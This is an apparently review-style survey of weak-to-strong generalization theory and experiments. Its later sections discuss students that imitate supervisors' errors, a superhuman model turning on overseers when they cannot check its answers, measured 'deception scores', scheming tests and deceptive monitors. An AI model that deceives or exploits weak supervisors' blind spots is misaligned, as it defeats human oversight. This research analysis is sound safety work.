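The agents' methods rely heavily on the student's existing knowledge, so it may be possible to leave the supervisor out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) does this with an algorithm that searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the pretrained model can predict from one another. On two benchmarks, one of school mathematics problems and one of questions that invite common misconceptions, training on these labels worked as well as training on true labels. On such tasks, a high PGR isn't evidence that the weak supervisor contributed much. On other tasks, the student's knowledge seems harder to elicit. The methods that Wen and colleagues tuned by hand included a simpler form of unsupervised elicitation, and none exceeded a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences.

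*Allspark* (2026) describes several other recent methods, which transfer what a weak model learned during training rather than its answers. One of them, Direct-OPD, compares the weak model before and after reinforcement learning. If training doubled the probability that the weak model gives to a piece of text, the strong student gets a reward of log 2, or 0.69, for producing that text. If training halved the probability, the reward is −0.69. The student can then learn from the direction in which training changed the weak model, without having to copy the weak model's level of ability.

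### When the supervisor doesn't know the data

All the high figures come from supervisors labelling familiar kinds of data, or from filters trained on closely related questions. Jeon and colleagues tested supervisors on unfamiliar images. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet photographs, then had it label photographs with noise, blur and other kinds of damage. For 11 of the 19 kinds, the student trained on those labels did worse than AlexNet.

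Results were similar on images from wildlife cameras, hospitals and satellites, where the supervisor had been trained on images from other locations, hospitals or years. On the wildlife images, AlexNet scored 43.8%, the student 46.8%, and the ceiling was 94.8%. Averaged over the three datasets, plain training recovered less than 2% of the gap.

Their own method, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors that differ only in their random starting weights. The student first trains on images that all the supervisors label the same way. Training then alternates between updating the student and updating the weight given to each supervisor. In most cases the most accurate supervisor ended up with the largest weight, although the method uses no true labels. RAVEN raised the average PGR to 16% with three supervisors and to 19% with five to seven, so about four fifths of the gap remained.

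## Why a student can do better than its supervisor, and when it does not

A student that does better than its supervisor must disagree with it, mostly where the supervisor is wrong. Explaining this requires identifying what stops the student from copying the labels it trains on, and why this affects the supervisor's errors more than its correct answers.

### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave a geometric answer for regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. Write $f^*$ for the true function, $f_w$ for the supervisor, $f$ for the trained student, and

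$$d(f, g) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big]$$

for the average squared difference between two functions. The misfit is $d(f, f_w)$, the error that the student still makes on the supervisor's labels after training. The argument has three premises:

1. The student is the function closest to $f_w$, as measured by $d$, among all those open to it.
2. The set of functions open to it is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members.
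3. The true function $f^*$ is in that set.

There is no premise about the supervisor, which can be any function at all. The conclusion is

$$d(f, f^*) \le d(f_w, f^*) - d(f, f_w)$$

In words, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit.

The proof moves the student a small step towards the truth. For $t$ between 0 and 1, let $f_t = f + t(f^* - f)$. This is a weighted average of $f$ and $f^*$, so by premises 2 and 3 the student could have chosen it. By premise 1 it is no closer to the supervisor than $f$ is:

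$$d(f_t, f_w) = d(f, f_w) + 2t\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f^* - f)(f - f_w)\big] + t^2 d(f, f^*) \ge d(f, f_w)$$

Subtract $d(f, f_w)$ from both sides, divide by $t$ and let $t$ shrink to zero. What remains is $\mathbb{E}[(f^* - f)(f - f_w)] \ge 0$. Now split the supervisor's error at the student:

$$d(f_w, f^*) = d(f, f^*) + d(f, f_w) + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f^* - f)(f - f_w)\big]$$

The last term is not negative, so the supervisor's error is at least the sum of the other two, which is the inequality.

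The same thing happens with points in a plane. Suppose the truth is at the origin, the supervisor is at (1, 2), and the student can only be on the horizontal axis. The supervisor's squared error is 1 + 4 = 5. The student ends up at (1, 0), the point on the axis closest to the supervisor, where its squared error is 1. The misfit between the two is 4, which is exactly the reduction in squared error, 5 − 1. The student avoids the vertical part of the supervisor's error because it can't leave the axis, but it copies the horizontal part in full.

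The student can move either way along a straight line, so the cross term must be exactly zero and the gain equals the misfit. The same holds when training adjusts only a final linear layer on top of fixed features, a common way to fine-tune a model.

If the student can represent the supervisor exactly, the gain disappears. A student that could represent any point in the plane would match the supervisor at (1, 2) and have the same error of 5. A set of functions that includes the truth but excludes the supervisor's mistakes therefore helps here, while greater capacity in itself does not.

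### When the premises fail

If the truth moves from (0, 0) to (0, 2), off the student's axis, the student now does worse than its supervisor. The supervisor at (1, 2) has a squared error of 1, while the student at (1, 0) has a squared error of 5. The student can also do worse when its set of options is not convex. Suppose it can choose only (0, 0) or (3, 0), the truth is at (0, 0), and the supervisor is at (2, 0). The student picks (3, 0) because that point is closer to the supervisor, and its squared error is 9, compared with the supervisor's 4.

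Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for when the true function lies slightly outside the set and the number of labels is finite. If the best function in the set has error $\varepsilon$ and there are $n$ labels, the bound on the student's error grows by terms of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $n^{-1/4}$. Both terms shrink slowly, and halving the second takes sixteen times as many labels.

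They tested the inequality first on artificial data, with a two-layer network supervising an eight-layer one on 100 tasks, and the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. This still held when they added a nonlinear function after the last layer, which makes the set non-convex. When they swapped the networks' roles, the misfit matched the accuracy the student lost. When they gave both networks much less data for learning their features, the eight-layer network learned worse features than the two-layer one and behaved like the weak model.

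The fit was looser on real data, where small networks supervised a larger one in predicting properties of molecules. One use of the inequality is to choose among several supervisors by picking the student with the lowest upper limit on its error, which is supervisor error minus misfit. On a dataset of how readily molecules dissolve in fat, this picked the best of eight students, but that student's error was 1.07, above the supposed limit of 0.90. On a dataset of solubility in water, the limit for the chosen student was −0.89, which is impossible for a squared error. On a third dataset, the rule picked a student with an error of 5.00 when another had 3.84. The extra terms are clearly not small in practice, though the ranking was often useful.

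The inequality doesn't explain the language-model results on its own. Burns and colleagues adjusted all the weights of their large models, so the set of functions the student could learn was not convex, and a model that size could probably fit nearly any labels given enough training. Their image experiment is closer to the inequality's assumptions, since they trained only a linear classifier on DINO's fixed features. But even with true labels that classifier reached only 64% or 75% accuracy, so the student's set did not contain the true labeling function.

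### Classification and cross-entropy

The proof uses squared error, while classifiers usually train on cross-entropy. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, credit two papers from 2025, one by Mulgund and Pabbaraju and one by Yao and colleagues, with extending the analysis to a wider class of losses that includes the reverse KL divergence. "Reverse" refers to the order of the two models. Training on cross-entropy amounts to minimising KL(supervisor ‖ student), whereas the reverse version minimises KL(student ‖ supervisor). If the student's possible probabilities form a convex set that includes the truth, the projection argument then gives

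$$\mathrm{KL}(f^* \| f) \le \mathrm{KL}(f^* \| f_w) - \mathrm{KL}(f \| f_w)$$

The order matters. Suppose the true probabilities of cat, dog and truck for a blurred photograph are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the supervisor gives (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and the student must give dog and truck equal probabilities. The supervisor's KL divergence from the truth is 0.237.

| Loss | Student's probabilities | Divergence from truth | Gain | Misfit |
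|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | (0.556, 0.222, 0.222) | 0.132 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Cross-entropy | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.193 | 0.045 | 0.096 |

With ordinary cross-entropy, the student still improves, but by less than half of its misfit. All of these probabilities also make "cat" the top answer, so an improvement in divergence may not change accuracy. The convexity premise is also harder to satisfy than in regression, because averaging the probabilities of two softmax classifiers usually gives probabilities that no single classifier of that kind can produce.

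Charikar and colleagues expected the general idea to carry over to classification, probably with an extra term in the loss, such as the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used. They also pointed out that any misfit moves the student towards the truth in their regression setting, but in classification it can matter which of the supervisor's mistakes the student does not copy.

### Correcting labels and filling gaps

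In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) dealt with classification directly. Their supervisor can be as crude as a rule that labels film reviews containing "incredible" as positive and those containing "horrible" as negative, and leaves the rest unlabelled. They distinguish pseudo-label correction, in which the student correctly classifies examples that the supervisor mislabelled, from coverage expansion, in which the student does well on examples that the supervisor didn't label.

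To illustrate the first effect, suppose ten negative reviews are close paraphrases of one another. Eight contain "horrible" and two contain "incredible", as in "it's incredible how bad this film is". The rule correctly labels the eight negative and wrongly labels the two positive. A student that gives all ten the same label will contradict two of the rule's labels if it chooses negative and eight if it chooses positive. Training favours negative, so the student is right on all ten.

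For the second effect, take "a moving film with superb acting", which the rule leaves unlabelled. It is close in meaning to "an incredible film with superb acting", which the rule labels positive. A student that gives both the same answer gets the unlabelled review right too.

Both examples depend on how the student represents text. A student that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would then match every label, including the wrong ones, and have no basis for classifying reviews that contain neither word.

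The theory turns "close" into a neighbourhood, such as the set of fluent paraphrases of a review. It needs the student to give most examples the same answer as most of their neighbours, and it needs the correctly labelled examples to have enough neighbours among the mislabelled ones. A number $c$ measures the second condition, called expansion: any sufficiently large set that makes up a share $p$ of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours among at least a share $cp$ of the mislabelled ones. (In fact this has to hold only for sets that the student's own possible answers could pick out.) Within one class, let $\alpha$ be the supervisor's error rate, which must be below one half, and $e$ the rate at which the student contradicts its labels. For a student that never changes its answer within a neighbourhood, and that fits the labels reasonably well,

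$$\text{student's error} \le e + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

A perfect student disagrees with the supervisor's labels exactly when they are wrong, so $e = \alpha$ and the bound is $\alpha(2 - 1.5c)$. The bound is below the supervisor's error only if $c > 2/3$.

The bound for unlabelled examples needs them to have neighbours among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled ones. It is

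$$\text{student's error} \le \max\left(q,\; \frac{e - c\alpha}{c(1 - 2\alpha)}\right)$$

where $q$ is the size below which sets needn't expand. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $e = 0.15$, $c = 0.8$ and a small $q$, the student is wrong on at most 11% of examples for which it had no labels at all.

Earlier results of this type required students whose predictions stay the same under every small change to an input. Lang and colleagues proved a version for students that are consistent only on average. This suits ordinary networks much better, because they nearly always have adversarial examples.

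They also tried to check the premises, which is rare in this literature. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a network that turns sentences into lists of numbers, and the task was to judge film reviews from IMDb. A paraphrasing model and GPT-4 supplied the neighbours. The errors below are the worst of five runs:

| True class | Supervisor's error | Measured $c$ | Bound | Student's error | Student's error, unlabelled reviews |
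|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% | 29% |

For negative reviews, expansion was high and the student corrected most of the wrong labels. For positive reviews, expansion was low, the bound did not guarantee any improvement, and the student did not improve on its supervisor. The bound for negative reviews comes from a tighter version of the theorem, so it is lower than the simple formula gives.

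This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset with two classes. The measured values of $c$ may also be too high, because finding the set that expands least is intractable and Lang and colleagues used a randomised heuristic to search for it.

### Learning a harder feature from easy examples

Unlike these two theories, the analysis by Oh and colleagues follows the training process itself, for two small image networks. Each of their artificial images has two patches with signals that indicate the class and one with only noise. Some signals are easy to learn and others are hard, much as a dog's face might be easier to learn than its tail.

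The supervisor is linear, so it multiplies each patch by the same weights and adds up the results. It can't use a hard signal $\nu$, because $\nu$ appears as $+\nu$ in some images of a class and as $-\nu$ in others. If $+\nu$ contributes 2 to the score, $-\nu$ contributes −2. The supervisor does no better than chance on images with only hard signals, and if these make up a share $p_h$ of the data, its error is at least $p_h/2$. The student has a layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. One unit can respond to $+\nu$ and another to $-\nu$, and both can count towards the same class, so the student makes no errors under some setting of its weights.

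The student learns the hard signals from images that contain both easy and hard signals. The supervisor uses the easy signal to label these images correctly, so the student sees the hard signal with the right label. This works only if such images are common enough compared with images that have only hard signals, which the proof assumes. The proof also assumes a high-dimensional input, small random starting weights and a small learning rate.

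What gradient descent then does depends on how many images the supervisor labels:

- With few images, the student memorises all its labels, including the wrong ones. Its test error can still be close to zero if the number of images $n$ is large enough. The deciding quantity is $n p_b^2 \|\nu\|^4 / (\sigma^4 d)$, where $p_b$ is the share of images with both signals, $\sigma$ the noise level and $d$ the size of a patch. Below a certain constant, the test error is at least $0.12\,p_h$.
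- With many images, the student learns the signals before it memorises noise. At a certain early point in training it gives the true answer for every training image, even those that the supervisor mislabelled, and its test error is close to zero.

Oh and colleagues did not prove what happens after that early point, but in their simulations accuracy often fell back to the supervisor's level or below it. As the student becomes confident about the correctly labelled images, they contribute less and less to the loss, so the mislabelled images dominate the later updates and undo what the student has learned.

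In the simulations, 30% of images had only hard signals, and the supervisor scored 85.1%, against an expected 85%. With 75 training images, the deciding quantity is about 0.5, and the student ended up close to the supervisor. With 2,000 images, the quantity is about 13.5, and the student did better than the supervisor. With 20,000 images, the student was nearly perfect early in training and then got worse.

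A test on altered photographs of handwritten digits is less convincing. Oh and colleagues dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to 2% of their brightness to make them hard to recognize, added noise around the edges, and put two digits side by side. The task was to tell whether the digits were odd or even. The student's accuracy was 1.4 points below its supervisor's with 500 images, 2.4 points above with 1,000 and 0.7 points above with 2,500. The theory predicts this rise and fall. But the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of between 1.2 and 4 points over five runs, so only the gain at 1,000 images is easy to distinguish from random variation.

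### Early stopping in random-feature networks

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, showed that a student can outperform its supervisor without pretraining or learning features. Their models are two-layer networks with a fixed, random bottom layer, so training adjusts only the top layer. The student differs from the supervisor only in having more units. The supervisor is as accurate as its size allows, and the student trains on the supervisor's outputs.

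A wide enough student can represent the supervisor exactly, so by the misfit inequality it gains nothing if it trains to the end. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives formulas for the student's error throughout training. In these formulas, an infinitely wide student ends up reproducing its supervisor, so all of its improvement comes from stopping early.

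Early stopping helps because the student learns some parts of a function faster than others. Any function splits into components $e_i$, each with its own learning speed $\psi_i$. After training for time $t$, an infinitely wide student has learned a fraction $1 - e^{-\psi_i t}$ of the supervisor's component $i$.

Suppose the truth is a single component of size 1 and the supervisor's squared error is 0.01. Because the supervisor is the best fit that its units allow, its output must be 0.99 times the truth plus an unrelated part with a squared size of 0.0099. The first part contributes only 0.01² = 0.0001 to the error, and the unrelated part contributes the rest. Say that the true component has speed 1 and the unrelated part has speed 0.001:

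| Training time | Share of true component learned | Share of unrelated part learned | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.8% | 0.00011 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 0.0041 |
| no limit | 100% | 100% | 0.01 |

The best possible error here is 0.0001, the square of the supervisor's error, because the supervisor's labels contain only 99% of the truth and the student can't recover the rest. Medvedev and colleagues proved a general limit of this kind, and Oliveira and Paquette found that ReLU networks can reach it. In their setting, the inputs are points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, the supervisor has $d^\alpha$ units and the truth is a polynomial pattern of degree $k$. If $\alpha$ is greater than $k$, the supervisor's error is of order $d^{-(\alpha - k)}$, and a student whose training stops at the right time has an error of order $d^{-2(\alpha - k)}$, the square of the supervisor's.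 For $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, the supervisor has about 32,000 units. Leaving out constant factors, its error is 0.03 and the student's is 0.001. If $\alpha$ is less than $k$, the supervisor has too few units to capture the pattern at all, and the student can't recover it no matter when training stops.

The results for ReLU networks assume that the random features behave like Gaussian ones. Oliveira and Paquette did not prove this, but their simulations agree closely with the formulas. Choosing when to stop training is a harder problem in practice. If the truth mixes simple and complex patterns, the complex ones take longer to learn, and by then the student has also learned some of the supervisor's mistakes, so the improvement can be smaller than quadratic.

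The quadratic limit applies to squared error, not classification accuracy. Wu and Sahai studied a simplified classification problem in which the supervisor's labels are barely better than random guessing. Depending on the setting, a student trained on these labels either generalises successfully or also guesses at random. A classifier only needs the right class to score highest, so a very faint signal can be enough if the errors cancel out.

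### Models that make different mistakes

In the plane example, the student copied the part of the supervisor's error that it could also represent. It should therefore gain more from a supervisor whose mistakes differ from its own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this with language models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

Counting how often two models agree isn't enough, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance. Their measure, CAPA, is

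$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement for questions with $K$ options is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1 - \bar p_1)(1 - \bar p_2)}{K - 1}$$

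where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. For example, if these are 0.7 and 0.8 on yes/no questions, the expected agreement is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. Models that agree 62% of the time have a CAPA of 0, and models that agree 81% of the time have a CAPA of 0.19/0.38 = 0.5. With four options the expected agreement is only 0.58, since two wrong models often choose different wrong answers.

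Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets. Students gained more on tasks where CAPA was lower, meaning that their mistakes were less like the supervisor's, and the relationship was statistically significant (p < 0.01). This fits the misfit inequality, but it is a correlation across tasks. Nobody varied how alike a pair of models was while keeping everything else the same, and the student may also have more unused knowledge on tasks where the two models differ a lot.

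Similarity between models also distorts evaluation. When Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark other models' answers without an answer key, all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after correcting for accuracy. One of these judges, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. A supervisor with this bias would tend to approve the mistakes it shares with its student.

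They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before. If the trend has continued, a supervisor and student from the same generation can now correct fewer of each other's mistakes.

### Supervisors on unfamiliar data

When Jeon and colleagues had AlexNet label images from unfamiliar places, plain training closed almost none of the gap between AlexNet and the ceiling, and on many kinds of damaged photograph the student did worse than AlexNet. The theory of Lang and colleagues gives a partial reason. It assumes the supervisor is right more than half the time within each class. AlexNet was right on only 44% of the wildlife photographs and 26% of the satellite images, so the assumption failed in at least some classes.

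This can't be the whole reason. On a two-class task with tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital, AlexNet was right 67% of the time, yet its student reached only 68%, against a ceiling of 98%. AlexNet's errors there were probably systematic. If the change of hospital makes it give a whole group of similar images the same wrong label, there are few correctly labelled neighbours to help the student correct those errors.

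RAVEN, their method with several supervisors, takes advantage of a side effect of unfamiliar data. Copies of AlexNet that differ only in their random starting weights perform about equally well on familiar images, but much less equally on unfamiliar ones, so it is worth finding out which copy to trust. The student trains on a weighted average of the $M$ supervisors' outputs:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\Big(f(x),\; \sum_{i=1}^{M} \theta_i f_{w_i}(x)\Big), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M} \theta_i = 1$$

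If three supervisors give "wolf" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, equal weights make the label 0.57, and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 make it 0.74. Each weight stays at $1/M$ during the first stage, which uses the images that the supervisors agree on. After that, updates to the weights and the student lower the same loss.

Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the loss equals the weighted sum of the student's losses against each supervisor. Updating the weights therefore favours the supervisor the student already agrees with most. The weights stay equal at first because the student's early answers are bad, and updating would favour whichever supervisor happened to give similar ones. Later, the student usually agrees most with the most accurate supervisor, presumably because correct labels are easier to predict from good features than mistakes are.

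The accuracies below are averages over ten runs. The last RAVEN column uses five supervisors for the hospital images and seven for the others:

| | One supervisor | Plain student | Student, equal weights (3) | RAVEN (3) | RAVEN (5–7) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 43.8% | 46.8% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 55.5% | 94.8% |
| Hospitals | 66.9% | 67.8% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.5% | 97.9% |
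| Satellites | 26.2% | 25.7% | 27.5% | 29.5% | 31.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet (familiar) | 54.9% | 66.8% | 67.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% | 74.5% |

Much of the improvement comes from having more supervisors. Averaged over the three unfamiliar datasets, a plain student scores 46.8%. Three equally weighted supervisors raise this to 49.8%, and starting with the images they agree on raises it to 50.5%. Learning the weights as well raises it to 52.0%. RAVEN did better on Amazon reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, where the ceiling is much closer. A one-billion-parameter supervisor scored 68.2% and its eight-billion-parameter student scored 71.1%, against a ceiling of 72.2%.

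RAVEN recovered less of the gap with more varied supervisors. It recovered about 10% when Jeon and colleagues combined AlexNet with two other small networks, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, compared with 16% for three copies of AlexNet. The supervisors' accuracy also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Still, it suggests that different mistakes are useful only if some supervisor is right where the others are wrong. When all of them give the same wrong answer, every weighted average of their labels is wrong too, and RAVEN selects that image for the first stage of training.

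## Whether results with weak models carry over to human supervisors

Burns and colleagues hope eventually to replace the small supervising model with people, and the student with a model more capable than people. They aim only to align the first model that can do alignment research (research on getting AI systems to act as people intend), then use it to find ways to align its successors. They assume this model would be only moderately superhuman, ahead of people by a factor of perhaps 10,000 in effective pretraining compute. They would like to learn from it, for example, whether some code contains a backdoor or whether a statement is true.

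The argument that weak-to-strong training could achieve this has five premises:

1. A very capable model already represents what its supervisors want.
2. Imperfect labels are enough to draw this out.
3. The model won't find it easier to learn what the supervisor would say.
4. Success on questions that people can check predicts success on questions they can't.
5. The student is not choosing how to generalise for ends of its own.

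Burns and colleagues don't claim that all of this is true. They list several of these points as assumptions to test.

### Whether the knowledge is already there

A model that can write complicated code on request probably also represents whether code does what the user asked. If so, the supervisor only needs to show the model which question to answer, without teaching it anything new.

The main objection is what Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. Their students' pretraining data probably already contained human-level answers to questions like those in the tests. Nobody has written down superhuman answers, so a model would have to acquire that knowledge some other way, and the knowledge may be harder to draw out. If so, the published results are too optimistic.

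Burns and colleagues reply with the experiment in which AlexNet supervised DINO networks that had been trained without labels. This answers part of the objection, since the students' knowledge was latent. But people recognise objects in photographs easily, and the categories were human ones. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether a model has a usable concept of "safe" for plans that no person can follow. Burns and colleagues have to assume that it does, and that the concept extends to new cases in a way people would endorse if they understood everything the model does. A model could be very capable even if these assumptions were false.

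### Whether flawed labels are enough

The best support comes from Uzunoğlu and colleagues (2026), who filtered weak labels and got nearly the same results on several tasks as with true labels.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, within its statistical framework, a student trained on weak labels doesn't converge on the true function as the data grow, because the supervisor's bias remains. In an accompanying experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weak models.

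The later results on competition mathematics show that this failure does not always happen. But the filter needs true labels, and for questions that nobody can check, those labels would have to come from questions that people can check. The evidence for this premise therefore depends on the two kinds of question being similar.

### Learning what the supervisor would say

Suppose people label 1,000 questions and get 900 right. A student that always answers truthfully contradicts 100 of the labels, while a student that predicts what people would say contradicts none. Training to fit the labels therefore favours the second student, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called a "human simulator" in 2022. If the 100 wrong labels are removed, both students fit the rest perfectly, and the outcome depends on which is easier for the model to learn.

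In the OpenAI experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that this encouraging trend may not hold when the supervisors are human, and they call the problem imitation saliency. Their students had never trained to predict the output of small language models, but pretraining on human text largely trains models to predict what people say, so future models will probably be very good at it.

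Giving the student its supervisor's answer in the prompt removed nearly all the improvement. Burns and colleagues also ran a less artificial test, with linear classifiers on top of a language model's features. Each supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student did little better than its supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor's labels much more often than those labels were right. In another test, they flipped the labels of the longest questions to create errors. Students learned this pattern much faster than they learned a real small model's mistakes.

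Some evidence also comes from human labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which fine-tuning on people's mistaken answers made language models worse than they were before, and another in which RLHF made models more convincing but not more accurate.

Their own experiments show how a model can pick up the wrong concept even without weak labels. They gave Llama 3.1 8B two solutions to each school mathematics problem, one right and one wrong, and added a remark that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. They tried methods for finding the truth inside the model using either no labels or labels for a much easier task. The remark lowered these methods' accuracy. On a set of public statements, most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when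 the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Combining methods only partly helped. If what people believe is more prominent inside a model than what is true, weak labels that reflect those beliefs will hardly correct the problem.

One reply is to look for properties that true answers should have, which doesn't require knowing the answers. Burns and colleagues suggest that a student's answers should be consistent, for example when the same question is worded differently. Checking this could expose a human simulator, but only on subjects where people are inconsistent, because the simulator would reproduce their inconsistencies.

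### From questions people can check to questions they can't

Researchers can only measure success where true answers exist, but they can train a model on easy questions and test it on hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that training on easy data recovered 70% to 100% of the benefit of training on hard data. If a model scored 50% on hard questions without supervision and 70% after training on hard questions, training on easy ones would raise its score to between 64% and 70%.

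The recovery may shrink when the difference in difficulty is large enough. Burns and colleagues saw something like this when they trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, rated below cutoffs of 800 to 1300. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher, but on puzzles rated above 2000 they did about as well as models without fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

A change of dataset can also cause trouble when the questions are no harder. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on weak labels from one set of human preferences and tested them on others of the same broad kind, such as other collections of judgements about harmlessness. The supervisors had one to two billion parameters and the students eight billion. In one case, a student was 1.48 points more accurate than its supervisor on the dataset it had trained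 on, but only 0.52 points more accurate on another. In a second case, a student with a PGR of 1,537.5% on its own dataset transferred negatively to another. (A PGR that large only means that the supervisor and the ceiling were almost equal.)

Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels replaces generally useful features with ones specific to the dataset. Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss:

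$$L = L_{\text{weak}} + \lambda D$$

Here $D$ is the mean squared difference between the student's internal activations and those of a frozen copy made before training, measured on the text of the two answers. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the student closer to its original state. In one test, this raised the student's lead over its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points. The method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student scored 2.61 points below its supervisor on new data.

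Even a good test on unfamiliar data can fail to reveal that a method relies on a shortcut. In work by Wen and colleagues, AI agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem was often correct, and could separate good code from bad by working out which model had written it. Methods that used these patterns also did well on test sets of harder problems, because those sets contained the same patterns.

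In *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, Ansh suggests a different way to choose the training questions. People may find a hard field easy to check because they have worked on it for longer. Designing secure cryptography, for example, might be as difficult as alignment research. A model could train under strong supervision in cryptography and then work on alignment, so it would have to generalise to a new subject but not to a higher level of difficulty. Ansh expects this to be easier, but says it's far from guaranteed.

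### A student with aims of its own

All of these tests assume that the student behaves the same way whether or not people can check its answers. Burns and colleagues assume that pretrained models will be intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so no reason to deceive. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, an essay from the same OpenAI project, is more cautious, describing the use of the method on tasks people can't check as a "leap of faith on generalization". A superhuman model would probably recognise when its supervisors were taking this leap, which would be a natural time for it to turn on them.

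Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, looked for a related pattern in existing models, mostly with seven billion parameters or fewer. The task was to pick the more harmless of two answers. Each student trained on 4,000 weak labels, both with and without a conflicting aim. In one version of the conflict, whenever the student already leaned toward the harmful answer, the loss rewarded that preference. In the other, the student also trained on 4,000 examples about helpfulness.

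The conflict made students give wrong answers to some questions that they otherwise got right. Yang and colleagues' "deception score" is the share of these questions that the strong model could answer confidently and the weak one couldn't. A model counted as confident if, after training on true labels, it gave the right answer a probability of at least 75%. If the conflict spoiled 200 answers and 60 were to questions of this kind, the score would be 0.3.

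When the models were trained as reward models, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. Scores rose with the gap in ability between student and supervisor. Results were similar when the student saw only which answer its supervisor preferred, not the probabilities. Using only the supervisor's correct and confident labels did not lower the scores, but training through an intermediate model lowered them somewhat.

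Yang and colleagues suggest that strong models detect what their supervisors don't know and are more inclined to misbehave in those cases. The loss offers a simpler explanation. Where the supervisor gives the harmless answer a probability $q$, the reward for harmful answers moves the student's best output from $q$ to $q/1.5$. If $q$ is 0.9, the student's output is 0.6 and it still picks the harmless answer. If $q$ is 0.7, the output is 0.47 and it picks the harmful one. The student's choice changes at $q = 0.75$, which is also the threshold for counting the supervisor as knowing the answer. The extra reward can therefore make a student keep picking the harmful answer only where its supervisor is unsure, and the student doesn't need to detect what the supervisor knows for this to happen.

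This would also explain why the scores rise with ability. Yang and colleagues infer that stronger models are more prone to deceive, because the scores rose faster than the share of all questions that the student knew and its supervisor didn't. But if the damage occurs only where the supervisor is unsure, the relevant share is how many of those questions the student knows. Suppose the supervisor is unsure about 60% of all questions, and a stronger student raises the share that only the student knows from 12% to 30% of the total. The expected score then rises from 0.2 to 0.5, an increase of 0.3, while the share of all questions rises by only 0.18. The numbers in their other experiments fit this explanation less well, but there too the supervisor's labels oppose a competing aim least where they are uncertain or wrong.

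The finding matters even if no model intended the damage. When a student model has to satisfy two aims, some of the damage occurs where its supervisor is least able to notice it.

Ansh describes an adversarial evaluation to test for real scheming. One team prepares copies of the student that try to undermine the training method, and another team has to show that the method works on them. This test may be too strict for weak-to-strong training, because a team that can shape a model's internals has more power than a scheming model probably would. Still, Ansh sees no clear way to be confident that the method would work on a scheming model.

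Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is more hopeful. If catching bad behaviour is easier than producing it, a monitor that uses its full ability should catch an agent of similar size. Weak-to-strong training could help produce such monitors. But the monitor would also be a strong model under weak supervision, so the argument holds only if the monitor isn't deceptive.

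### Optimising against a reward model

If the method produces a good reward model, the next step is to train another model to score highly on it. Rare errors then matter more. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets the highest possible score. This hardly affects the reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers. But if a system generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one of them is such an error is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that generating more answers makes such errors easier to find.

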